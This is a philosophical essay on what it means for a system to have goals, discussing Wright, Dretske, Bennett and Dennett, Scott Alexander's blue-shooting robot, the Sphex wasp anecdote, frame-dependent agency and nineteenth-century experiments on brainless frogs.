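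When a behaviour is inherited, the "because" refers to the behaviour's effects in the animal's ancestors. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) describes a family of such accounts, in which a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is present in the population. It also quotes a sceptical passage from the psychologist William James, who thought that survival could enter physiology only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future", since survival doesn't matter to the body itself. James's point doesn't refute Wright, because a behaviour can have spread for a certain reason even if nobody is watching. But it does make it harder to say that an animal that dies has *failed* at something, rather than merely died.

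Wright's formula also counts some behaviour as goal-directed when it isn't. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose equipment has a leaking gas hose. The gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose, so the leak continues because it tends to knock people out. But the hose isn't leaking in order to knock anyone out.

According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved programme inside the organism guides it to an endpoint, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. The programme exists before the process begins, so nothing in the future has to cause the process. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed too, yet we don't think of it as pursuing anything.

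Fred Dretske thought a suitable ancestry wasn't enough to give something a purpose. The scarlet gilia changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, and botanists say it does this in order to attract pollinators. Dretske replied that the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. On Wright's formula, the change of colour has an end, because attracting pollinators explains why plants of this kind do it. Dretske could accept that history and still deny that the plant itself has a goal.

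He wanted behaviour to depend on what an internal state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions for an action:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain movement when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

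A bird tries pecking at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already goes into a particular state when red pellets are in view. Learning connects that state to pecking because the state reliably indicates red pellets. From then on, the state makes the bird peck because of what it indicates. Dretske was willing to call this state a belief that there are red pellets ahead.

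Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be the only way to set up such a connection, when evolution or a designer could do it too. One quick answer is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. As Butlin says, this is unsatisfying. It assumes that they aren't agents, which is part of the question. A better answer is that an agent should be somewhat independent of the information its makers or ancestors built into it.

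Dretske's account has another gap. Suppose the pellets start to make the bird ill, but it keeps pecking anyway. The pecking still meets all three conditions, because they concern how the connection formed, not whether the bird still has any use for the result. So meeting them doesn't show that the bird now has the goal of eating pellets.

### Staying in existence

Some biologists and philosophers look for the source of goals in how an organism maintains itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that returning to a steady state is far too weak a test of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do something like this. But a cell also makes the enzymes and membranes that keep it running, and it has to keep making them because they decay. On this *organisational* view, a part or process has an end when it helps maintain the organisation that makes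 it possible. The system's first goal is therefore to keep existing, whereas a thermostat's target comes from its designer or user.

López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think this is enough for agency. They reserve the word for systems that also adjust how they deal with their surroundings in anticipation of what might happen.

*Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* makes a similar connection between goals and survival by comparing a lion with an iron bar. The bar responds to damp by rusting, and does so more reliably than the lion responds to a buffalo. But the lion's responses help it eat buffalo, and without the right food it would soon die and stop responding to anything. The paper also counts plants and wasps as acting for ends in this sense, though it denies that they act for reasons.

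The organisational view does not easily explain animals that die as a result of pursuing a goal. Mayr gave the salmon's return to the stream where it hatched as a typical case of goal-directed behaviour, and Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn there. The individual fish swims upstream, which is a difficulty for the reply that the organisation that continues is the lineage.

It also has trouble with goals that have little to do with survival, such as finishing a crossword. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* extends the view to behaviour by examining how goals and patterns of movement depend on one another. It treats an error as a breakdown in that coordination, without appealing to evolution. For example, a baby who has found a toy several times under one cloth will often reach for that cloth again, even after watching someone hide the toy under another.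 On this account, the mistake is a conflict within the baby's own goals and ways of moving. This makes goals like finishing a crossword easier to explain. But a smoker's routines can support one another well while the smoker is trying to quit, so such support isn't enough to determine which goals are the smoker's own.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a copied cat

A thermostat has a goal according to the feedback account, and it also meets Nagel's conditions. On Wright's formula its switching has an end, because it switches the heating on as a result of being designed to warm the room, though that doesn't make the end the thermostat's own. On the organisational view it has no goal of its own, because nothing it does helps to maintain the thermostat itself, and it would hold the room at 20 degrees in the same way while its circuits corroded.

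An ordinary thermostat also fails Dretske's test, because it hasn't learned anything. But a thermostat with a microphone could learn to start the heating when it picks up footsteps on the stairs, because footsteps have regularly come just before someone turned up the dial. It would have an internal state that correlates with people getting up, and it would have learned to produce heat in that state because of the correlation. That seems to meet all three conditions, so anyone who finds this result absurd will have to add a fourth.

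Many bacteria move towards oxygen by swimming straight for longer when conditions are improving and turning at random when they aren't. Such a bacterium doesn't measure its distance from a target, so the idea of a margin of error fits only loosely, but its behaviour is clearly plastic and persistent. The behaviour satisfies Wright's formula because swimming this way got the bacterium's ancestors to oxygen. It fits the organisational view best, since the oxygen helps power the chemistry that rebuilds the bacterium, including the parts it swims with.

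Dretske's account excludes the bacterium if it inherited the connection between what it senses and how it swims. It would be strange to exclude the bacterium but admit the thermostat with the microphone. Dennett's question seems a good one here, since natural selection also favoured the connection because of what the internal state indicated. Dretske's defenders can reply that selection shaped the lineage, whereas learning shapes the individual. That is a reason to doubt that the end is the bacterium's own, but not that its swimming is directed at an end.

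The last case is a duplicate. Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, even one put together in a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory builds an exact copy of an adult cat, and a mouse runs past. Like other cats, the copy heads for where the mouse is going to be and changes course when the mouse does.

On the feedback account, the copy is clearly chasing the mouse. On Wright's and Dretske's accounts, the chase has no goal. The copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so none of its behaviour occurs because of what such behaviour achieved before. On these accounts it would start to have goals after a week of catching mice, although an onlooker might see no difference in how it hunted. The organisational view attributes goals to the copy more readily, because its body is already maintaining itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson insist that self-maintenance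 takes time, since parts have to decay and be rebuilt, so perhaps the copy would have to live for a little while first, though it would not need to have grown up from a kitten.

Defenders of the historical accounts could compare the copy to a perfect forgery of a banknote, which isn't money. Some properties do depend on the past, and what a mechanism is *supposed* to do may be one of them. But we also attribute goals to animals to predict what they will do. If the mouse runs behind the sofa, the copy will go round the sofa after it, and for that prediction it doesn't matter whether the cat is a day old or five years old. A history of learning or selection explains how ordinary cats come to have goals, but it doesn't follow that a cat needs such a history to have one.

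## When a mechanical explanation replaces a goal

We can predict what the copied cat will do by assuming it wants to catch mice, but an engineer who had traced every circuit in it could predict its next pounce without mentioning mice. So perhaps learning how a thing works can show that it never had a goal. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used an imaginary robot to argue for something like this.

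### The robot that shoots blue things

The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret, and its program consists only of the following steps. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera round and measures the red, green and blue in the picture. Wherever the blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at that spot and moves on.

Somebody who watched the robot for an afternoon would probably say that it was trying to rid the world of blue. They might guess that a hospital built it to destroy cancer cells stained with blue dye. Alexander described two situations in which this explanation fails. In one, a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object into a room. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which achieves nothing, and it does the same every time it enters the room. In the other, someone fits a lens over the camera that inverts the colours. A machine with the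 goal of removing blue would have good reason to resist, but the robot lets it happen and shoots yellow things from then on.

Alexander concluded that the robot executes a behaviour and doesn't maximise or minimise anything. If anyone wanted to get rid of blue things, it was the robot's builders. We could keep the goal by rewriting it as "minimise whatever this camera registers as blue, except in holograms", but he thought this was like bending a curve to pass through every data point.

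Alexander then imagined that the robot contains an intelligent module, which can watch what the robot does but can't read the program or change its behaviour. Like the onlooker, the module concludes that its purpose is to destroy blue. It understands holograms, but the laser fires at them anyway. Once the lens is on, the module is ashamed of shooting yellow things and wonders why it can't summon the will to attack blue ones. He suspected that people also work out what they want partly by watching what they do.

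One of several objections from readers was that "here is the program, so there is no goal" is as bad an argument as "it's made of atoms, so there is no goal". The objection is right that a mechanical explanation alone doesn't rule out a goal, just as physics explains rainbows without showing that there aren't any. But Alexander also had evidence from the robot's behavior, since it doesn't act like something that wants less blue.

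The same reader proposed that the robot is a control system, like a thermostat, with a target of zero blue objects, and that firing the laser brings it closer to that target. A blue object that lasers can't damage would then be like the open window in the heater example. Alexander replied that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. But a thermostat doesn't need to contain a description of the room either. A stronger objection is that the robot hardly checks its results. It would fire again at an object that had survived if its next sweep happened to catch it, but it wouldn't turn back for one it had passed.

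Another reader noticed that the program doesn't even single out blue things. White light contains plenty of blue, so the robot would also shoot at white walls, and with the lens on it would shoot at black ones. Someone who knew the program could correctly predict what the robot would do in this situation, which nobody had watched, while someone relying on the supposed goal would get it wrong.

Another objection to the module example was that if your arm began to attack blue objects against your will, you would conclude that you had lost control of your arm, not that you hated blue. This seems right, and it suggests a different reading, in which the module has adopted a goal it can't act on, while the laser produces behaviour that serves no goal of its own.

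### One mechanism or many

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, offers a general test for cases like this. We may explain a set of behaviours by a goal only if two things are true:

1. On each occasion, the creature did what it took to be the way to get a certain thing.
2. No single mechanical rule covers all those occasions.

A mechanical rule, in Bennett's sense, links one kind of sensation to one kind of movement, with a few adjustable settings such as direction and distance. We can say that a thermostat tries to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but we can describe the same behaviour without a goal by saying that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Bennett thinks the goal explanation is then false, though it may be instructive. He expects people to agree about a chameleon catching flies, and to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they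 learned that one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained every catch.

The robot fails this test. One kind of sensation leads to one kind of action, with a setting for where to aim.

A moth circling a lamp might also fail this test. Suppose that light on one side always makes the moth turn by an amount that depends only on the angle of the light. That rule would explain every turn, so we would have no reason to say that the moth was trying to reach the lamp. This conclusion would apply only to its circling. The moth's feeding might still pass the test if it found food by several different cues and in several different ways.

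A hunting cat may respond to a rustle, a smell near a hole or a glimpse of a tail, and it may crouch, stalk, climb, leap or reach under a cupboard with one paw. The cues are alike mainly in being evidence of prey within reach, and the movements in being likely ways to catch it. A rule for any one of these responses would leave out most of the others.

Grouping behaviors by their goal also helps with prediction. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) gives the example of an animal facing a predator. A physiologist with nearly perfect knowledge of the animal's brain might predict that it will run to a tree and make roughly the movements of climbing. But if the prediction is slightly off, the animal might not hold on tightly enough, so the physiologist can't say whether it will do anything likely to save it. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that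 it will do something to improve its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

Donald Davidson thought the test implied that a creature could lose its goals because a scientist discovered how it worked. Bennett answered that the test depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. On this view, discovering the mechanism shows that the creature never had the goal.

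Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's account, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no desire for flies. Bennett accepts this if only one kind of sensation triggers the creature's movement. If many different cues trigger the same movement, the creature can still count as having a goal. For example, a monkey might give the same warning call in response to a shadow, a smell or another animal's panic.

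Accepting Peacocke's case still has a drawback. If a frog had only one way of catching flies and gave it up as soon as flies started to make it sick, it would be natural to say that the frog had wanted to eat flies and no longer did. The devaluation test is designed to detect this sort of change, but counting methods of capture would not reveal it.

A fully mechanical system can still count as having a goal, because "one mechanism" doesn't mean "one machine" or "one short program". A chess program may choose every move with the same search procedure, but the positions in which it attacks your queen share no simple visible feature. They are alike in that the attack looks likely to help the program win.

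Passing the test isn't quite enough, because a bundle of mechanisms might serve one result by coincidence. Bennett imagines a man who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and all of them happen to have the same system of government. That similarity doesn't explain why he hates any of them, and it gives us no reason to think he will hate the next city he visits that has the same system. Similarly, if a cat's ways of catching mice had come together by chance, seeing some of them would give us no reason to expect others.

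Two things could make the similarity more than a coincidence. Natural selection, or a designer, might have collected the mechanisms because they catch mice. Or the cat might be able to learn from its chases and keep the methods that work. Bennett thinks either is enough. The copied cat has no ancestors, but it can learn, so on this view catching the mouse is its goal from the first chase.

### Treating a thing as rational

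Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from how we predict things. We can take the *physical stance* and work out what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, or take the *design stance* and assume it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.

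When we take the *intentional stance* towards something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do what it believes will serve its desires. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way really has beliefs and desires.

Alexander used the same method on the computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV*. He couldn't have worked out its next move from its code, but he knew it would probably attack an undefended city on its border, because taking cities helps a player win. Alexander considered this a convenient way to model something that merely executes behaviour, whereas for Dennett, wanting to win requires only that the method work well enough.

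According to Dennett, treating something as rational has to help us predict behaviour that we couldn't easily have predicted otherwise. Correct prediction alone seems far too generous a test. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we picked its beliefs and desires to fit.

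The blue-shooting robot fails for a different reason. Treating it as rational does give us new predictions, such as that it will attack the projector and resist the lens, but these predictions are wrong.

Dennett takes a more generous view of the thermostat than Bennett does, though he regards it as the most minimal case worth discussing. Its "belief" that the room is cold is barely about the room, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. As we add such abilities, it gets harder to imagine any other job the device could do without changes inside it, so its internal states are much more plausibly about heat and this room.

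Bennett and Dennett both think that having goals is a matter of degree, but they disagree about what happens when a simple mechanical account is available. Bennett thinks the mechanical account replaces the goal, while Dennett thinks the goal may still be there, even if it is minimal.

### The wasp at her burrow

Dennett's favourite example of behaviour that only looks intelligent was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the usual story, she paralyses a cricket to feed her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour.

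The story makes it look as though the wasp isn't trying to store food. Someone who wanted the cricket underground would surely pull it straight in after the third or fourth inspection.

But Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but when he tried the same trick on another colony, the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of a related species on three days. She broke the pattern after four repetitions on two days and after seven on the other.

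Philosophers and cognitive scientists took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. His likely source, a popular work on biology, described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result. Keijzer found that Dennett used or mentioned the story over thirty years, and that many other authors stated it as a fact about these wasps in general.

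In the most thorough test he describes, from 1985, the biologist Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions around their burrows. Twelve wasps repeated their visits all fifteen times, ten pulled the prey in early, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. Many of the wasps did behave roughly as the story says, but the story is wrong about the species as a whole.

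The repeated visits may also have a purpose. Brockmann thought going back in was useful because prey can easily get stuck. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps, found that some go into the burrow partly to turn round, since they have to come out head first to grab the prey. If the experimenter keeps moving the prey, such a wasp can't skip the visit unless she finds another way to turn.

The wasps that broke the pattern did not necessarily have the goal of feeding their young, because a response that weakened with repetition would eventually produce the same result. Better evidence comes from one of Teschner's wasps, which was trying to get a caterpillar into a burrow on a steep slope. She failed six times to grab it quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she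 turned. This looks like finding a new means to the same end, though it is only one wasp on one occasion.

A rigid step doesn't show that the whole activity is rigid. Another wasp in Keijzer's history looks after several nests at once. She inspects each larva and its supply of caterpillars, and what she finds affects how much food she brings, even the next day. A man who always pats his pocket before leaving the house, even when his keys are in his hand, may still have planned his journey carefully.

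### Whether goals depend on the observer

If having a goal means that someone can usefully predict you by it, your goals might seem to depend on who is doing the predicting. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency generally. They start from an account on which a system is an agent if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
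2. It is the source of its own actions.
3. It has goals or norms.
4. It adapts what it does in light of them.

On their view, whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on how we choose to describe it. When a person explores a room with a stick, for example, we can count the stick as part of the agent or as part of the room. We can say that a bird is the source of its flapping, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. But formal methods for finding agents in a causal diagram can give different answers depending on which variables the diagram includes.

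Researchers sometimes try to infer from a system's behaviour what rewards it is maximising. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits the behaviour, because if no outcome is better than any other, the system could not have done better. To get a more informative answer, researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations.

Whether the blue-shooting robot adapts also depends on what we count as adaptation. It adapts in the sense that it behaves differently when it detects different colours, but not in the sense of changing its rule, which always stays the same.

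Abel and colleagues call a set of choices about all four conditions a *reference frame*. They say that whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They leave open how to choose one, but suggest that a principle based on Dennett's view could be to prefer frames that predict or explain well.

Abel and colleagues show convincingly that "is it an agent?" is often an incomplete question, but their case that the choice of frame is arbitrary is weaker. A train's speed is also relative to a frame, but physicists can translate it from one frame to another, and everyone agrees on the results. Abel and colleagues offer no such translation and leave a mathematical version for later work. Some choices are also better than others for a given purpose. The reward of zero is like the lectern's desire to stay put, except that it is useless for prediction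 because it fits every possible behaviour.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises a more specific proposal, which measures how strongly a system pursues a goal by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese scores highly, and one that turns at random scores low. But if there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so the measure gives every mouse a score of zero, including one that is searching hard.

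They also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and any of these desires could lead it along the same path. An experimenter could rule some of them out by replacing the cheese with bread or a yellow block, but finer distinctions would always remain.

This shows that goals are imprecise, but not that they exist only in the observer's mind. People's goals are imprecise too. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer has no particular number in mind, but certainly wants beans.

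Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They infer that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so a goal has no fixed internal signature. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because a better method might have succeeded and networks that only sort points hardly have goals. Still, it is very plausible that different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and for Bennett this is what makes it worth talking about goals.

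Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measurements show how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, similarly assumes that treating something as an agent is optional and that there are generally many ways to do it.

### Patterns that are there anyway

We can rule out more interpretations of an animal's behavior by looking at more than one action. Bennett points out that any single action fits countless pairs of desires and beliefs. If an animal climbs a tree, we could say that it wants to be warm and thinks there is a fire at the top, or that it wants food and thinks the treetop is edible. But an animal's basic desires usually change slowly, or for visible reasons such as a large meal, and its beliefs depend on what it can see, hear and smell. An interpretation has to respect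 both constraints across everything the animal does.

It is easier to work out an animal's beliefs from its actions when we already have a good idea of what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses for most animals, so we can often infer their beliefs this way. Some uncertainty will remain, as Bennett and Dennett both accept, but much less than if we consider only the single climb.

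Dennett also replies more directly to the charge that goals depend on the observer. He imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. They don't need the idea that he wants to buy shares, but they would miss that he could have placed the order through quite different movements, with the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to treat the broker as rational, but whether doing so works is an objective matter.

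*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) turns this into a more precise test. In a picture made of 900 black or white dots, listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, we can send the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes at most ten bits, so twenty exceptions would take about 200, and the whole description would be far shorter than 900 bits. If the dots are random, no description will be shorter. Dennett says that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

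How well a goal describes an agent's behavior doesn't depend on who finds the description useful, just as whether buses run to their timetable doesn't depend on the passengers. "It is after the mouse" is a good description of the cat because it is short and covers a great variety of movements. "It wants less blue" is a poor description of the robot because it needs exceptions for holograms, lenses and white walls, while the robot's program describes the same behavior without exceptions.

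The philosopher of science James McAllister raises a difficulty for theories of this kind. Data contain many patterns, so we need some way to tell which are evidence of a real phenomenon. Dennett accepts part of the point. Two interpretations of a person's behaviour might be about equally good, and then there may be no further fact about which is correct. But many other interpretations will still be plainly worse.

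If two real patterns can coexist, then finding a mechanism doesn't by itself refute a goal. The evidence that the robot didn't want less blue seems to be its failures with the hologram and the lens, rather than its program. The program explains those failures, but an observer could have found them without reading it.

One of Alexander's readers suggested a harder case: a second robot that behaves exactly like the first but keeps a simple map of the world as a grid of coloured squares. It predicts that shooting a blue square will change the square's colour, and it shoots because it prefers a map with less blue. This robot also shoots holograms, because its map cannot represent a projector.

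Only the second robot has a goal representation. Yet both fail Bennett's test, and Dennett's test can't separate them if all their behaviour is the same. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly objects that accounts based only on behaviour risk confusing agency with a good imitation of it. To tell the robots apart, we could alter the second one's map to predict that shooting would leave blue squares blue. The second robot would then have no reason to fire, while the first, which predicts nothing, would keep shooting.

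## Purposive behaviour without the higher brain

Nineteenth-century physiologists investigated what an animal's behaviour depends on by removing parts of its brain and seeing what it could still do. If pursuing an end requires reasoning or will, and these require a brain, then a frog without a brain should stop doing anything that looks purposeful.

### Pflüger's frog

The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published the best-known of these experiments in 1853. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, describes the version that students later learned from physiology textbooks:

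1. Destroy the frog's brain but leave its spinal cord, and hang the frog from a hook. Dip a piece of filter paper in acetic acid and touch the frog's thigh with it.
2. Note which foot the frog uses to wipe the acid away.
3. Rinse the frog in water and wait five minutes.
4. Cut off the foot that did the wiping, and put acid on the same thigh again.

The frog usually wipes with another foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface if there is one, instead of just waving its stump.

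The physiologist Marshall Hall had already explained the first wipe as a *reflex*, in which a signal travels from the skin to the spinal cord and straight back to the muscles, without involving the will. The second wipe is harder to explain this way because the frog seems to show means-end flexibility, getting the same result by another means when it has lost its usual one. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness separate from the brain's.

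A simpler explanation is that acid on the thigh excites both legs, but one responds sooner. Normally that leg would remove the acid before the other starts. If that leg's foot is missing, the acid would stay and the irritation would build until the other leg moves. The frog would then switch feet without registering that its first method had failed.

An observation by Pflüger's English ally, the critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, fits this explanation. Lewes lightly touched the eye of a frog that had kept only its spinal cord and the lowest part of its brain, and the eyelid closed. After three or four touches the frog raised a foreleg to push the irritant away, and after more it turned its head aside. So a frog in this state will go through a series of different responses if the irritation continues. A frog that had noticed that blinking didn't help might do the same. If the frog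 went straight to the more effective response the next time, that would be better evidence that it had noticed.

In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported even more impressive behaviour in frogs that had undergone such an operation. They swam to the surface when they were under water. When Goltz put an inverted jar in one frog's way, it swam back down until it was clear of the rim, and then up again outside. Another frog would hop towards a distant window when someone irritated its hind legs, going round a barrier on the way. When Goltz moved the barrier to block that route, the frog took a different one.

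The jar is a better test than the amputated foot, because the frog has to move away from the surface to reach it. A device that always reduced its distance from the surface would stay pressed against the top of the jar. Still, a reflex to dive whenever its head met something hard would also get the frog out, so it would help to know how the frog responded to obstacles of other shapes.

### What each part of the brain contributes

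People called all these frogs brainless or decapitated, which hid large differences between them. In his early reports, Lewes didn't mention which parts of the brain he had destroyed. Later experimenters were more careful and soon agreed on most of the facts. From top to bottom, a frog's brain includes the cerebral hemispheres, the optic lobes, the cerebellum and the medulla oblongata, which joins the spinal cord. The table combines Klein's history with the biologist T. H. Huxley's 1870 summary in *Has a Frog a Soul*.

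| What the frog keeps | What it can still do | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the hemispheres | See, swallow, jump, swim and keep its balance in difficult positions | Doing any of this unprompted, including feeding itself |
| Cerebellum, medulla and spinal cord | Jump | Keeping its balance in difficult positions |
| Medulla and spinal cord | Breathe, and turn over when someone lays it on its back | Jumping |
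| Spinal cord only | Pull its legs away from acid and wipe the acid off | Breathing and turning over |

Klein calls Goltz's frog in the jar decapitated, but a frog with only a spinal cord will lie on its back wherever someone puts it, so Goltz's frog had probably kept much of its brain. The frog that hopped round the barrier had lost only its hemispheres. Pflüger's result, however, doesn't require any brain. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that a frog will switch feet even after losing its medulla.

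### Had the frog practised?

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements before the operation. The spinal cord may have been repeating them, much as a pianist can play a familiar piece while thinking about dinner. Reid would have called the pianist's playing a habit and classed it as mechanical.

Pflüger's side could reply that frogs also solve problems they have never met. If an experimenter puts acid on one leg of a frog with no brain and holds that leg at a right angle to the body, the frog gradually raises its other leg into the same position until it can rub the acid off. Huxley called this "an entirely new case", since a frog would not ordinarily face it.

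This reply rules out a fixed stock of movements that the frog learned one by one, but not a general rule, learned or inherited, that takes the leg's position into account. Similarly, someone who can catch a ball can catch one on a path no ball has taken before. Klein says that Lotze's answer had long been discredited by the time a Harvard textbook hinted at it in 1911, but only the version that relies on a fixed stock of movements deserved to be discredited.

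Later researchers measured what the spinal cord adjusts and how. Giszter, McIntyre and Bizzi (1989), in *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, filmed intact frogs and *spinal* frogs, whose spinal cords had been disconnected from their brains. Spinal frogs can wipe almost any place on their bodies and legs, and they wiped their backs in essentially the same way as intact frogs. The further forward the irritant was, the further forward they put the foot, and the relation was close to linear.

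Sergio and Ostry (1993), in *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, put tiny pieces of acid-soaked blotting paper at eight places on the backs of spinal bullfrogs. Four frogs provided most of the data, with about ten trials at each place. These frogs too adjusted the foot to how far forward the paper was, but not to how far it was from the midline. They didn't need to, because a bullfrog's extended foot covers one whole side of its back, and a different part of the foot hit the paper when it was further out.

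In the same experiment, the frogs showed less flexibility than the word "choice" suggests. One frog adjusted its reach mainly at the knee and another mainly at a joint in the foot. But whenever a particular frog put its foot in the same place, its joints were within about five degrees of the same angles, so each frog had only one way to reach a given place.

Allowing for posture requires information about where the legs are. Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Afferent Roles in Hindlimb Wipe-Reflex Trajectories*, studied this in 45 spinal frogs that were wiping one hind leg with the other. The starting position of the wiping leg affected how strongly some muscles contracted and when others began. After they cut the leg's sensory nerve roots, the foot set off in a different direction and overshot its target, though in about a fifth of the frogs they compared, the cut made little difference to the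 foot's path.

Frogs can also correct a wipe that has already begun. When the moving leg hits an obstacle, the touch triggers an extra push that combines with the rest of the movement and carries the foot around it. Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, found that the size of this push depended on how hard and when the leg hit the obstacle, but its duration stayed about the same. The frog seems to add a ready-made piece of movement rather than work out a new path.

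These findings explain how a spinal cord could solve Huxley's "new case" without any idea of a clean leg. It has a few adjustable movements, and signals from the skin and joints determine their settings. A single back-wipe is therefore much like the aim of the blue-shooting robot. Wiping as a whole is a little more like the cat's hunting, since frogs use different movements for the back, the belly and the hind legs, but all of them remove irritants. Natural selection may well have kept them all because they do this, which would give wiping an end on Wright's formula.

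### Lewes's dilemma

Lewes thought the frogs presented a problem for anyone who took reflexes to be mechanical. Klein calls his argument the *mechanist's dilemma*, and it can be set out like this:

1. We can tell that an intact animal has sensation and will only from some outward sign in its behaviour.
2. Whatever sign we choose, a brainless animal shows it too.
3. If the sign is good evidence in one of these animals, it is equally good evidence in the other.

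It follows that either brainless animals have sensation and will, or we have no good reason to think that intact animals do. The second option would also cast doubt on our reasons for thinking that other people have minds, because we know about their minds from their behaviour too.

Lewes illustrated the argument with a frog whose brain was intact but whose spinal cord he had cut about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled away on its front legs and dragged the hind ones. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if the first result shows that the hind legs had lost their connection to the will, as most people would say, then the second shows the same of the front legs. He concluded that each segment of the frog has its own centre of will.

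The third premise is open to challenge, because other knowledge can weaken evidence. A voice behind a door is good evidence that somebody is in the room, but much less so once we learn that the room has a radio. Huxley thought that people with spinal injuries provided such knowledge. If the middle of a man's spinal cord is badly damaged and someone irritates his foot, his leg pulls up violently, but he feels nothing and can't control the movement. Huxley inferred that a frog's spinal cord probably has no feeling or will either.

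This is reasonable evidence, but it can't refute Pflüger. The man can report only what his brain feels. If his lower spinal cord had feelings of its own, he could not know about them or mention them. Huxley later admitted that logic could not force anyone to give up Pflüger's position, though he thought it could not be proved either.

The second premise is more vulnerable. In 1858 Lewes himself named two signs of will, choosing between means and acting *spontaneously*, by which he meant from some inward impulse. Frogs without hemispheres don't act spontaneously. Lewes eventually gave up this sign, partly because he thought nobody could draw a sharp line between spontaneous and reflex behaviour. For example, we say a dog wags its tail spontaneously when it sees its master, although the sight sets off the wagging.

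He was right that the line is blurred, but a frog that goes out to catch flies is still obviously different from one that won't eat until somebody puts meat in its throat. If we count seeking food as a sign of will, the intact frog shows a sign that the brainless frog doesn't, and the dilemma fails.

In 1874 Huxley accepted that the brainless frog behaves purposively but denied that such behaviour is a sign of conscious control in any animal. He said that consciousness accompanies the body's workings as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive, without affecting how it runs. Klein describes this as an early form of *epiphenomenalism*, the view that conscious experience has no effects.

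Huxley had earlier attacked the idea that a soul directs purposive movement. He imagined a frog cut in two just in front of the medulla, with the head and the trunk sent a hundred miles in opposite directions. Each part would act as purposively as before. If only one part had the soul, the other would show that matter can act purposively without one. If both had it, the soul would have either split in two or stretched across two hundred miles, and Huxley couldn't see how such a soul differed from matter. Pflüger accepted that souls could divide, and thought that a kitten with a severed spinal cord had two.

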